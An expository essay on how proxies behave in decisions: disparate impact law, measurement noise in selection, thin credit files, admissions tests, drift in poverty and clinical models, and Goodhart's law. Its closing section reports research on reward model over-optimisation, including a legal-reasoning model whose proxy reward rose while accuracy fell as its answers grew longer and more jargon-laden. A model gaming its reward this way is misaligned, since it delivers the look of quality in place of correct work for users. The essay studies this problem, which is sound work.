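American law already has a rule much like Fagan's, called *disparate impact*. It began in 1971, when the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose tests and diploma requirements excluded Black workers without sufficient justification. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. A worker must show that a neutral practice puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer as well and does less harm. The worker does not have to prove intent, which is why Banks and colleagues consider this the main legal framework that can apply to a model's proxies.

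The federal government is now trying to abandon the disparate impact doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to stop using it as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the doctrine violates the Constitution because it requires policies that rebalance outcomes by race. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed its lending rules to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*). The change took effect in July, and two organisations sued over it on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

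An agency can't repeal a statute, however. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the employment regulator's reading of disparate impact unconstitutional, but the opinion left the statute in place, along with private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Mortgage lenders also still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). A mortgage applicant can therefore still challenge a postcode field in a lender's model because of its effects. Under the CFPB's reading of federal credit law, a credit card applicant challenging the same field would have to prove intentional discrimination, though some states' laws are broader.

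Banks and colleagues see a more lasting threat in the Supreme Court's view that the Constitution requires government to be colorblind. A model can infer race from proxies without anyone considering race, but comparing two models to find the one with less effect on Black applicants requires someone to consider it. The Court might come to treat that comparison as the violation.

European law gives less weight to whether discrimination is intended. The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Predictive value helps to meet that condition but isn't enough by itself. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied the directive to a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed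 meters out of reach, about six metres up, in a mainly Roma district, saying this was to prevent tampering. The court held that using the district in this way could even amount to direct discrimination, and left the decision to the Bulgarian court. In 2011 it also ended an exemption that let insurers set premiums by sex, although sex helps to predict both car accidents and length of life.

### What a ban can cost

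The most common reply is that barring a predictive field makes predictions worse. This follows mathematically when the label is the true outcome and the field adds real information, but the loss may be small. If repayment scores in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 20, removing all information about group raises the typical error only from 19.4 to 20. The available evidence mostly suggests a modest loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a model with two inputs predicted rearrest nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137. Most of those inputs therefore added little, but the finding doesn't measure the effect of barring group-linked fields, because the smaller model still used one, the number of past convictions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that when the label is itself a proxy, removing a field can improve predictions of the true outcome.

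A ban can also hurt the people it should protect. The clinic could correct for C's low spending only because it knew that C had poor access to care. Mikhaeil and colleagues' diabetes model needed data on insurance status to correct for missed diagnoses, and a ban on using that data would have prevented the correction. This objection is well supported when the field reveals an error in other data, but it doesn't justify using the field to charge the same people more.

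Both arithmetic and a field experiment support the claim that bans push weight onto other proxies. Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, partly to help Black men. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers that had previously asked about records, white applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more afterwards. Once employers could no longer ask, they apparently used race to guess who had a record.

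Those employers could infer race from applicants' names, whereas a model without names would have to rely on other group-linked fields. Using race as a substitute was also already illegal, so a defender of the laws could blame weak enforcement. But the experiment is a strong argument against barring a single field and leaving the rest of the decision unexamined. Disparate impact and indirect discrimination rules are less prone to this problem because a court can look at whom the whole process turns away, whichever field led to the rejections.

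## Who gains and who loses when one group is measured less precisely?

Aigner and Cain showed that an unreliable test needn't change a group's average pay, but their argument is about wages, which everyone gets. A bank, a college or a clinic with time for only two phone calls must choose some people and turn down the rest, so it matters how many of a group's estimates exceed the cutoff. Noise can change that number a great deal without biasing anyone's score.

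### A strict bar and a lenient one

In a variant of the employer example, both groups have the same distribution of skill, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One group takes the good test, with a noise variance of 25, and the other takes the bad test, with a noise variance of 300. Their raw scores have standard deviations of 11.2 and 20, respectively. If the employer corrects for noise by shrinking each score towards the mean, the standard deviations become 8.9 and 5. The group that takes the bad test therefore has more widely spread raw scores but more tightly bunched corrected scores.

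In both groups, 6.7 percent of people have a true skill above 65, and 93.3 percent above 35. The table shows how many pass when the employer sets the bar at each level.

| Rule | Good-test group | Bad-test group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score above 65 | 9.0% | 22.7% |
| Corrected score above 65 | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Raw score above 35 | 91.0% | 77.3% |
| Corrected score above 35 | 95.3% | 99.9% |

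Which group gains depends on how high the cutoff is and whether the employer corrects for noise. If the employer uses raw scores, a less precise test helps the group it measures when the cutoff is high, because many average people pass by luck. It hurts the group when the cutoff is low, because many average people fail by bad luck. Correcting the scores reverses both results, because an employer who knows the test is imprecise puts little faith in very high or very low scores.

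Imprecise measurement can hurt a group's best members even when the group's pass rate is high. On raw scores with a bar of 65, someone with a true skill of 70 passes the good test 84 percent of the time and the bad test only 61 percent of the time. For someone with a true skill of 50, the chances are 0.1 percent on the good test and 19 percent on the bad one. Correcting the scores lowers the chances of the person with a skill of 70 to 60 percent on the good test and 1 percent on the bad one, where passing now takes a raw score of 110. At a strict bar, then, strong members of the badly measured group lose out with or without correction. At a lenient bar, correction benefits the group's weak members. With a corrected bar of 35, someone with a skill of 30 passes the good test 40 percent of the time and the bad test 99 percent of the time.

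Even if these corrected scores are unbiased on average, they can cut a strong candidate's chances from 60 percent to 1 percent because of which test the candidate took. People who see reliance on proxies as sound inference accept such scores. A model that made the error of giving every score the same weight, however noisy, would act more like the raw-score rule and would favour the less precisely measured group at a strict cutoff.

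### When the number of places is fixed

A college with too few places can't admit everyone who meets its standard. Suppose the two groups are equally large and there are places for 10 percent of all candidates. The college could admit the candidates with the highest raw scores, the highest-scoring 10 percent of each group, or the candidates with the highest corrected scores.

| Rule | Raw score needed (good test / bad test) | Good-test group selected | Bad-test group selected | Average skill of those selected |
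| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest raw scores | 69.8 / 69.8 | 3.9% | 16.1% | 59.9 |
| Equal rates | 64.3 / 75.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 62.2 |
| Highest corrected scores | 61.1 / 85.4 | 16.1% | 3.9% | 63.0 |

Perfect tests would give equal rates and an average of 67.5.

Here, equal selection rates raise the average skill of those selected by more than 2 points compared with ranking everyone by raw score, although people usually assume that equal rates lower quality. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* that equal rates always beat the raw ranking if skill and noise are normally distributed and the groups have the same true distribution. When fewer than half of the candidates get in, the raw ranking takes too many from the noisier group, and the best possible rule selects from that group at a lower rate than from the other.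 As the noisier group's share of the places rises, the average skill of those selected rises to a single peak and then falls. Equal rates lie between that peak and the raw ranking, so switching to them from the raw ranking always raises average skill. When more than half get in, the raw ranking takes too few from the noisier group, and equal rates again raise average skill. A looser requirement, that each group's rate be at least 80 percent of the other's, never does worse than the raw ranking.

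This result matters for decision makers who don't know how noisy their scores are, or who aren't allowed to use group membership to correct them. It doesn't help those who already correct their scores. In the table, moving from corrected scores to equal rates lowers average skill by 0.8 points and admits about two and a half times as many people from the badly measured group. Whether that is a good trade is a value judgment.

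These findings depend heavily on the assumption that both groups have the same true distribution of quality. Emelianov and colleagues relaxed it using the results of 384,977 students in a 2009 Indian entrance exam, where men had a higher average and a wider spread than women. They treated the real marks as true quality and added simulated noise. Selecting men and women at equal rates improved the average quality of a small intake by up to about 30 percent when the noise was much larger for women than for men, but lowered it by about 2 percent when the noise was similar.

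They also studied hiring in two stages, where an interview reveals the true quality of everyone on a shortlist. Shortlisting the groups at equal rates helps if the shortlist has barely more people than there are jobs, or if it includes more than half of the candidates. Equal rates can do harm when the shortlist is between those sizes, though the loss in the examples was never above 2 percent.

In *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) model a college that knows how noisy and how biased each measure is for each group, and removes the bias completely. They prove that if the college admits fewer than half of its applicants, it still admits too few from the group it measures less precisely. Better information about the other group makes this worse. The people admitted from the less precisely measured group also have a lower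 average skill, because the college has trouble telling which of that group's applicants are strong.

The college required a predicted skill of 58.8 from everybody, but in the last row of the table the people admitted average 63.6 in the good-test group and 60.8 in the bad-test group. A well-known test for discrimination, which goes back to Gary Becker, would wrongly suggest from this gap that the college favoured the badly measured group. The test treats it as a warning sign when the people admitted from one group outperform those admitted from another, since this suggests that they had to clear a higher bar. In this case, strong members of the badly measured group fared worst. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, likewise warns that averages over everyone admitted can mislead about where the bar was. The comparison has to be between people who only just got in.

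### Why a fixed bar behaves differently

Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove that with a fixed selection rate, reducing noise never lowers the share of selected people who meet a standard, whatever standard we choose. This holds for any distribution of true values, and even if the errors are correlated with them.

There is no such guarantee with a fixed bar. With the raw bar of 35, a perfect test would pass 93.3 percent of people, with an average skill of 51.4. The good test passes 91.0 percent, with an average of 51.6, and the bad test passes 77.3 percent, with an average of 51.9. The bad test gives the highest average because many of the people it wrongly rejects have a skill between 35 and 51, and excluding them raises the average.

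Lu and Smits measure the loss from each mistake as the distance between the person's true value and the bar, so wrongly rejecting someone just above the bar adds little. By this measure, more noise never reduces the loss. In the example, the loss is 0.2 points per applicant for the good test and 2.2 for the bad one. For normally distributed values and independent noise, they show that the average among those accepted can rise with noise only if a perfect test would pass more than about 80 percent of people. A programme that accepts nearly everyone could therefore find that its participants from the badly measured group do slightly better than the others, and conclude that its screening works. In the example, however, that screening rejects at least 16 percent of the group even though they qualify.

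Who gains and who loses from better information also depends on whether the employer sets a bar or fills a fixed number of places. Suppose an employer that corrects for noise replaces the bad test with the good one. With a bar of 65, the badly measured group's pass rate rises from 0.1 to 4.7 percent, and the other group's stays the same. With places for 10 percent of candidates, the badly measured group's rate rises from 3.9 to 10 percent, while the other group's falls from 16.1 to 10. The new test closes the gap between the groups in both cases. It would also close the gap if the employer had been using raw scores with a bar of 65, but it would do so by cutting the badly measured group's pass rate from 22.7 to 9.0 percent.

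To narrow the gap, better measurement has to be targeted at the group that is measured less precisely. At the corrected bar of 65, halving the noise variance of both tests raises the pass rates to 5.6 and 0.9 percent and slightly widens the gap.

Fixed bars also work less well if the pool of candidates changes. Arbuzov simulated 100 candidates competing for 10 places while their average quality shifted without anyone noticing. Taking the top 10 captured 96 percent of the quality that a perfect selector would have found, whatever the shift. A bar set in advance fell from 85 percent to 64 percent, mostly because it left places empty. Filling every place is a mistake, however, if a weak pool should produce fewer admissions.

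### What a stable proxy does for the badly measured group

Suppose the employer now looks at schooling as well as the test. Schooling is a stable proxy, with a noise variance of 100 in both groups on the same scale as the test. The table shows how many people in the group the test measures less precisely pass each bar when the employer combines the two measures correctly.

| Evidence | Above 65 | Above 35 |
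| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad test only | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Bad test and schooling | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Same, but schooling reads 10 points low for this group | 0.5% | 92.2% |

The rates for the good-test group barely change, at 5.0 and 95.0 percent instead of 4.7 and 95.3. Almost all of the effect falls on the people the employer knew least about.

When the bar is strict, a stable proxy mainly helps the badly measured group, because strong members can use it to show that they are strong. It helps the group even if it understates members' skill by 10 points and nobody corrects for it. The understatement would have to reach about 18 points before the group was better off without the proxy. When the bar is lenient, almost everyone in the group already passes because the employer knows so little about them, and any new evidence can only lower the group's pass rate.

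I would not rely too heavily on the 18 points, since the figure depends on where the bar is set. With a fixed 10 percent of places, accurate schooling data would double the group's selection rate, from 3.9 to 7.9 percent, but a bias of 10 points would cancel that gain. Still, the example weakens the case for banning a proxy simply because it understates one group. If the decision is strict and the other information is poor, removing the proxy can hurt that group more than keeping it.

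### Thin files and American mortgages

For lenders, a *thin* credit file, which records only a few loans or a few years of borrowing, is a version of the bad test. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied thin files using credit reports on 50 million anonymous Americans from 2009 to 2017, which they matched with marketing data, property records and information on lenders. They classed the quarter of mortgage applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income, and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to an ethnic or racial minority. They examined VantageScore 3.0, a common commercial credit score.

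Since refused applicants have no mortgage to repay, the researchers checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* says such loans correlate "very closely" with mortgage default, which overstates the link. Among people who did get a mortgage, this measure flagged 35 percent of those who fell behind on it, and 42 percent of the people flagged had fallen behind on their mortgage.

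When one applicant who later defaulted was compared with one who didn't, the credit score correctly ranked the defaulter as riskier 86.3 percent of the time among non-minority applicants and 80.5 percent of the time among minority applicants. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The figures were 86.8 percent for higher-income applicants and 78.7 percent for low-income applicants.

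There are two obvious explanations. The scoring model might fit minority borrowers badly, because most of its training data came from other people and the law doesn't let it use race, or their files might hold less information. To find out, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 facts about each. In the most accurate model, the gap between minority and non-minority applicants was 4.7 points. Training a separate model for each group left it at 4.8, and giving both groups equal weight in training left it at 4.6. This is strong evidence against the first explanation, so a better algorithm using the same files probably won't help.

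The score ranked pairs correctly 72 percent of the time for people with one or two accounts and 85 percent for people with ten to fourteen. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have a past default or to have never had a mortgage, and scores predict less well for people in either group. Together, these differences in files accounted for 46 percent of the gap for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income applicants.

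Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past defaults. Payday lenders often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan records to the models did not narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson think that less stable incomes may make some people's defaults harder to predict from any file, though their evidence is only suggestive. They mention that bank-transaction records might also help, but they did not test this.

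These results best fit the inference view. The models predicted default, which is close to what a lender wants to know, so a badly chosen outcome can't explain much of the gap. Refitting them made no difference, so they weren't simply making poor use of the data in the files. But people whom lenders refuse have no repayments to show later, so the information about them can stay poor even if every lender reasons perfectly.

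### What equal precision would change

To estimate how many approvals the noise prevents, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender that combines the credit score with everything else it knows, shrinks the result according to how noisy it is, and approves everyone above a break-even threshold. They also needed to know how risky the last people approved were. American regulators periodically examine banks on their lending in poorer neighbourhoods, and banks lend more freely there shortly before an examination, so Blattner and Nelson estimated this risk from defaults among the extra borrowers.

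In the fitted model, the noise in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. The researchers then gave the disadvantaged groups scores as precise as everyone else's, without changing the applicants' actual risk.

| | Approved now | Approved with equal precision | Gap now | Gap with equal precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority applicants | 37.4% | 45.4% | 17.1 points | 9.1 points |
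| Low-income applicants | 35.7% | 36.5% | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |

Equal precision would remove about half of the disparity for minority applicants, but it would shrink the gap for low-income applicants by less than a point. The paper's summary wrongly applies the larger reduction to disadvantaged groups in general. Low-income applicants' scores were only about 1.2 times as noisy to begin with, and more precise scores identified bad risks as well as good ones, so the rate of mistaken approvals fell from 9.9 to 5.5 percent. The estimate for this group is also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to it.

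Approvals for non-minority applicants stay at 54.5 percent throughout because the bar is fixed. Minority applicants gain because, in the model, they face the strict, corrected case, in which the lender refuses most of them and discounts whatever it can't measure well.

But the model assumes that lenders discount noisy scores. They may not use race to do so, though they can see when a file is thin. If lenders didn't discount for noise, it might be getting some minority applicants approved, and more precise scores would help those applicants less or even reduce their approvals. The estimate of one half therefore applies to lenders who already make sound inferences. Another simulation supports the idea that extra evidence protects people whom scores measure badly. When the researchers removed all information except the credit score, the rate of mistaken refusals rose from 9.7 to 14.0 percent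 for minority applicants, but only from 3.2 to 3.9 percent for others.

### Dropping an admissions test

Requiring more information can place a burden on the people who have to supply it, and they may be the ones least able to bear it. This is the main complaint about the SAT and ACT, the tests that many American colleges have required. Garg and colleagues cite research by Joshua Hyman which found that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college, another five would do so but never take either test. However, a University of California task force reported in 2020 that scores were more predictive for under-represented students than for others. The university stopped considering the tests anyway, while MIT brought them back in 2022.

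In the model Garg and colleagues use, a college combines several measures, and a student who hasn't taken a required test can't apply. Suppose half of all students attend schools the college knows well, and the college has places for 10 percent of all students. Grades and letters have a noise variance of 100 for students from familiar schools and 300 for students from unfamiliar ones. The test has a noise variance of 100 for everyone, and skill has the same distribution in both groups as before.

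| Policy | Share of places going to unfamiliar schools | Average skill of those admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test required, everyone takes it | 46% | 63.8 |
| Test required, half of students from unfamiliar schools take it | 30% | 62.9 |
| Test required, a quarter of them take it | 18% | 62.2 |
| No test | 31% | 60.8 |

If everyone can take the test, dropping it hurts students from unfamiliar schools, because the college then relies on grades and letters that it can't interpret. Dropping it helps them only if fewer than about half of them would have taken it. In every case shown, dropping the test lowers the average ability of admitted students. But if only 30 percent of each group took the test, requiring it would give an average of 58.6, and dropping it would raise that average.

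Garg and colleagues prove that such tipping points exist in general, for both diversity and ability, and depend on how informative the other measures are. If everyone has access to the test, dropping it always lowers the average ability of those admitted from each group, but can still improve diversity if the test was the measure that most favoured the better-known students. Simulations using data from the University of Texas at Austin produced realistic cases where dropping the test improved every outcome measured and others where it made every outcome worse.

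Students also decide whether a test is worth the money. If the top college requires it and the second choice doesn't, a fairly good student who is sure of getting into the second may skip the test, while a weaker student whom the second would reject takes it as a gamble. The top college can then end up with less able students than its rival. In one simulation with an expensive test, both colleges dropped it, although the top college would have had better students if both had kept it.

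The real-world evidence that Garg and colleagues cite is thin. Emilio Borghesan estimated that banning the SAT would slightly increase the number of low-income students and barely change the number from under-represented minorities. After Berkeley stopped requiring the GRE, a graduate admissions test, applications from under-represented minorities to its doctoral programmes rose by 42 percent, compared with 19 percent for graduate applications overall. But this happened during the pandemic, and the figures count applications rather than offers of admission.

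Many colleges have instead made the test optional, which lets them consider scores without requiring them, but they must then decide how to interpret a missing score. If a college assumes that a missing score would have been average, everyone with a below-average score will withhold it. The college then has reason to treat a missing score as a bad sign, which hurts students who never had a chance to take the test. A more direct remedy is to keep the test and remove the barriers to taking it. Several American states have made the SAT or ACT compulsory in public schools, paid the fee and offered it at more convenient times.

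### When candidates respond to the rules

The last big assumption in most of these models is that skill is fixed. But people might put less effort into building skill if they expect an employer to discount their scores. An older model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz predicts that the less precisely measured group will make less effort and earn lower wages as a result.

When candidates compete for a limited number of places, the group measured less precisely can end up over-represented. In Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, candidates choose how much effort to make, effort raises their expected quality, and the decision maker corrects for noise. If the reward is small and there are few places, the badly measured group is under-represented. If the reward is very large and effort is equally hard for everyone, the badly measured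 group works harder, and the well-measured group is under-represented.

The result changes again if effort is harder for one group, perhaps because its members can't pay for preparatory courses. When rewards are very large, that group is then under-represented however precisely the decision maker measures either group, though cheaper preparation might close the gap.

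## When does a proxy stop tracking its target?

The selection rules above assume that the relationship between a score and its target stays the same. The clinic's shuttle bus accidentally changed that relationship by raising C's spending without making C any sicker. A proxy can also fail because people rely on it, for example if patients learn that higher bills will get them a phone call. If the relationship changes only through occasional accidents, the clinic can re-estimate its weights now and then. But if relying on spending makes it misleading, the new weights will soon become inaccurate too.

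### A formal definition

Write T for the target, P for the proxy and G for the group. A proxy has drifted between two dates if

Pr(T | P, G) at the first date ≠ Pr(T | P, G) at the second date

People in the same group with the same proxy value now have a different distribution of need. Among patients with poor access to care, $10,000 of spending meant a need of 8 before the shuttle bus and 6.25 afterwards. The definition also applies to comparisons between two places or two uses of the same proxy.

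*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator of AI Performance Variations* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) uses similar terms from machine learning. It distinguishes a change in the mix of inputs (*covariate shift*), a change in how common each outcome is (*prior probability shift*) and a change in the probability of an outcome given the inputs (*concept shift*). Drift is a concept shift in which the outcome is the target itself, which may not be recorded anywhere. If more patients have high bills but each dollar still indicates as much need as before, the inputs have shifted but the proxy has not drifted.

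A proxy can become less reliable even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a diagnosis code is assigned to 80 percent of patients who have an illness and 10 percent of those who don't. If 20 percent of all patients have the illness, 67 percent of those with the code have it. If the illness becomes half as common, only 47 percent of those with the code have it.

### When the recording process changes

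In *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction*, Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015) studied patients with suspected infections at two Boston hospitals. They compared the billing codes for acute kidney failure with a fixed laboratory definition based on blood levels of creatinine, a waste product.

| Patients with suspected infection | 2005 | 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had the kidney failure code | 2,857 | 4,924 |
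| Met the laboratory definition | 3,144 | 2,338 |
| Share of laboratory cases that had the code | 59.3% | 87.5% |
| Share of coded cases that met the laboratory definition | 65.2% | 41.5% |

Kidney failure became much more common when measured by diagnosis codes, but no more common, and perhaps less so, when measured by blood tests. The two measures probably diverged because of both more careful record-keeping and financial incentives. In 2007 Medicare, the American public insurer for older and disabled people, began tying hospital payments more closely to how ill patients were, and hospitals worked hard on their documentation. Doctors also gave the code to milder cases, and the average rise in creatinine among patients given the code fell from 1.99 to 1.49 milligrams per decilitre.

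The code came to miss fewer real cases, but a model trained on 2005 data would have overestimated how ill coded patients were in 2013. Some of the unconfirmed cases were probably real but mild, since the researchers deliberately set a high laboratory threshold. The change also made hospitals look better than they were. The death rate fell from 17.9 to 14.7 percent among patients with a code for any kind of organ failure, but only from 14.1 to 13.8 percent among those with clinical signs of organ failure.

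Sometimes a recording system changes overnight. In October 2015, American hospitals switched to a new edition of the international list of diagnoses, which increased the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tracked a model trained on data from patients up to 2013 to predict the risk of heart failure and stroke. The model's accuracy declined gradually, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015.

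Fernández-Narro and colleagues also linked the switch to worse predictions of deaths in hospital. The admission years in their data are accurate only to within a year, so the timing is imprecise. But a new list of diagnoses doesn't change who has died, so the problem must have been in the inputs or in their relation to death. When codes also serve as the labels, a change in coding can affect both the inputs and the outcomes the model is trained to predict. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that calibration shifted for models of delirium and sepsis that used billing codes as labels. It suggests that labels based on laboratory values would be more stable, but did not test this.

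### When the population or the economy changes

Governments in poor countries rarely know what people earn, so many use a *proxy means test*, which predicts poverty from facts such as the number of rooms in a house, the number of children and whether there is indoor plumbing. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries choose aid recipients this way.

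Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) used ten years of national surveys from four African countries in *Moving targets* to measure how quickly these tests go out of date. Even with fresh data, the average error rate was 42.4 percent, counting both poor households the test missed and better-off ones it let in. The rate rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically update their data every five to eight years, by which time the error rate would be between 51 and 56 percent.

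About three quarters of the decline came from outdated household data, such as a record of a tin roof that the family has since replaced. The rest came from changes in what a given roof or number of rooms indicates about poverty. The programme uses the roof on file as its proxy, so the whole decline counts as drift, whereas only the smaller part would count if the proxy were the household's present roof. Re-estimating the weights without visiting households again would fix only that smaller part. The researchers recommend re-estimating the weights and revisiting households every one to three years.

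Togo had no list of poor households when the pandemic began. Its emergency programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers around the capital, then expanded to the countryside with money for 29 percent of people in the poorest areas. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that helped choose recipients by predicting poverty from people's calls, texts and other phone use. The table shows each method's exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29 percent it would miss.

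| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone data | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons (smaller areas) | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Up-to-date proxy means test | not available | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

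Phone data did best of the methods that were feasible in the countryside, but still missed more than half of the poor. Even that figure depends on a proxy, because the rural survey was too short to measure consumption. The researchers instead used a proxy means test to define who was poor, and that test captures about 48 percent of the variation in consumption. In the national simulation, which used consumption itself, a simple rule based on occupation did slightly better than the phone model. Novissi's original rule did worse than chance at finding the poor, but it was meant for a different target, people who had lost work in the lockdown.

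These errors are not unusual, and they come mostly from a fixed mismatch between the proxy and its target, not from drift. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, cites a review of 42 poverty programmes in 25 countries in which every programme had an exclusion error of at least 44 percent. Drift adds to them. When the phone data or the model was about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10 to 14 percent, a loss nearly as large as the phone model's advantage over choosing by area.

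A similar model in Haiti became less accurate over time, and refitting might not fix it. *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) followed 505 phone users for about two years. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37. For a new model trained on the later data it was only 0.32, although the paper's abstract reports that the new model did better. With so few people, the gap between the two models could be chance, but phone records may have become less informative. The researchers point to apps such as WhatsApp, which hide calls and texts from the phone company, and to the pandemic's effects on where people went and how they used their phones.

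Proxies can also fail after a sudden shock. Researchers at the World Bank explain that houses, assets and education change slowly, so when a shock cuts people's incomes, a model that relies on these facts predicts hardly any change in poverty. More sophisticated algorithms fail in much the same way, because the inputs contain no sign of the shock. Anyone can record a tin roof accurately, but in a crisis this can hide the proxy's failure, because the records stay complete and precise while what they indicate about poverty changes.

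### Selecting hard on the proxy

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that the statistical patterns behind monetary policy tend to break down once policymakers try to use them to steer the economy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

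*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways a proxy can stop tracking its target, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. Picking high scorers also picks people whose scores were raised by lucky errors (*regressional*). Extreme scores may lie outside the range where the usual relation holds (*extremal*). Raising the proxy may not improve the target because something else causes both (*causal*), as when a model writes longer answers because good answers happen to be long. Someone may also manipulate the proxy on purpose (*adversarial*).

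The regressional mechanism follows from the earlier formula for a single test, which moves each reading part of the way back to the group average. If a proxy has reliability g, a reading of p overstates need by (1 − g)(p − m) on average, where m is the group average. The overstatement grows with the reading. Suppose need has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, and spending, the proxy, equals need plus noise with a variance of 100. Reliability is then 0.5.

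| Patients selected by spending | Average spending reading | Average need | Correlation between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 74.8 | 62.4 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 87.7 | 68.8 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 97.6 | 73.8 | 0.25 |

Among the patients with the highest readings, spending is a much weaker guide to who is sickest, and it increasingly overstates their need. This isn't drift, because a given reading means the same as before, and a clinic that knows the formula can expect both effects. Selecting more strictly also still finds sicker patients, so the clinic has no reason to stop.

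A proxy can stop tracking its target among the highest scores if very large errors are more common. In a crude example, 99 percent of spending records are perfect and a billing mistake adds 100 points to the other 1 percent at random. The top 10 percent of patients by spending have an average need of 66. The top 1 percent consists entirely of mistakes, and its average need is 50, the same as for patients chosen at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the general result. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak. If both the goal and the errors have power-law tails and the errors' tail is thicker, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. An audit of ordinary patients could easily miss this failure at the top.

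Optimising a measure that leaves something out can also do harm even when the measure has no noise. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines two equally valuable things, x and y, with a limited budget (2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20). Suppose someone starts with 3 of each and maximises only x. At first they can spend the unused part of the budget, and the total rises from 6 to nearly 6.6. After that, more x means less y, and they finish with 4.25 of x and none of y, less than they started with. Someone who starts with 2 of each also finishes at 4.25, but for them this is slightly better than the 4 they started with. Neth shows that maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than at the start if completely losing some unmeasured feature could never be worthwhile. The theorem concerns only the long run, so it can't be used to work out when to stop.

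### Over-optimisation in AI training

AI developers meet this problem when they train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's ratings to predict how good an answer is. The target is the quality of the answer and the proxy is the reward model's score. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so that they could see the true score as well as the proxy. In one method they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed the curve

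gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, while the proxy score continues to rise.

Picking the answer with the highest proxy score from many leads to scores where the proxy is unreliable, but a given score still means the same thing for the original model's answers. Training the language model on the scores can cause true drift, because the model starts to produce new kinds of answer, for which a high score may mean something quite different.

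*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained to reason about law. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on a test of only 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. A larger test of 320 questions at the end of training also showed a decline. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

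Over-optimisation isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Errors matter when they favour the kind of answer that training encourages. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Developers can delay that stage by collecting new human ratings and retraining the reward model, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the last.

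### When people respond to the score

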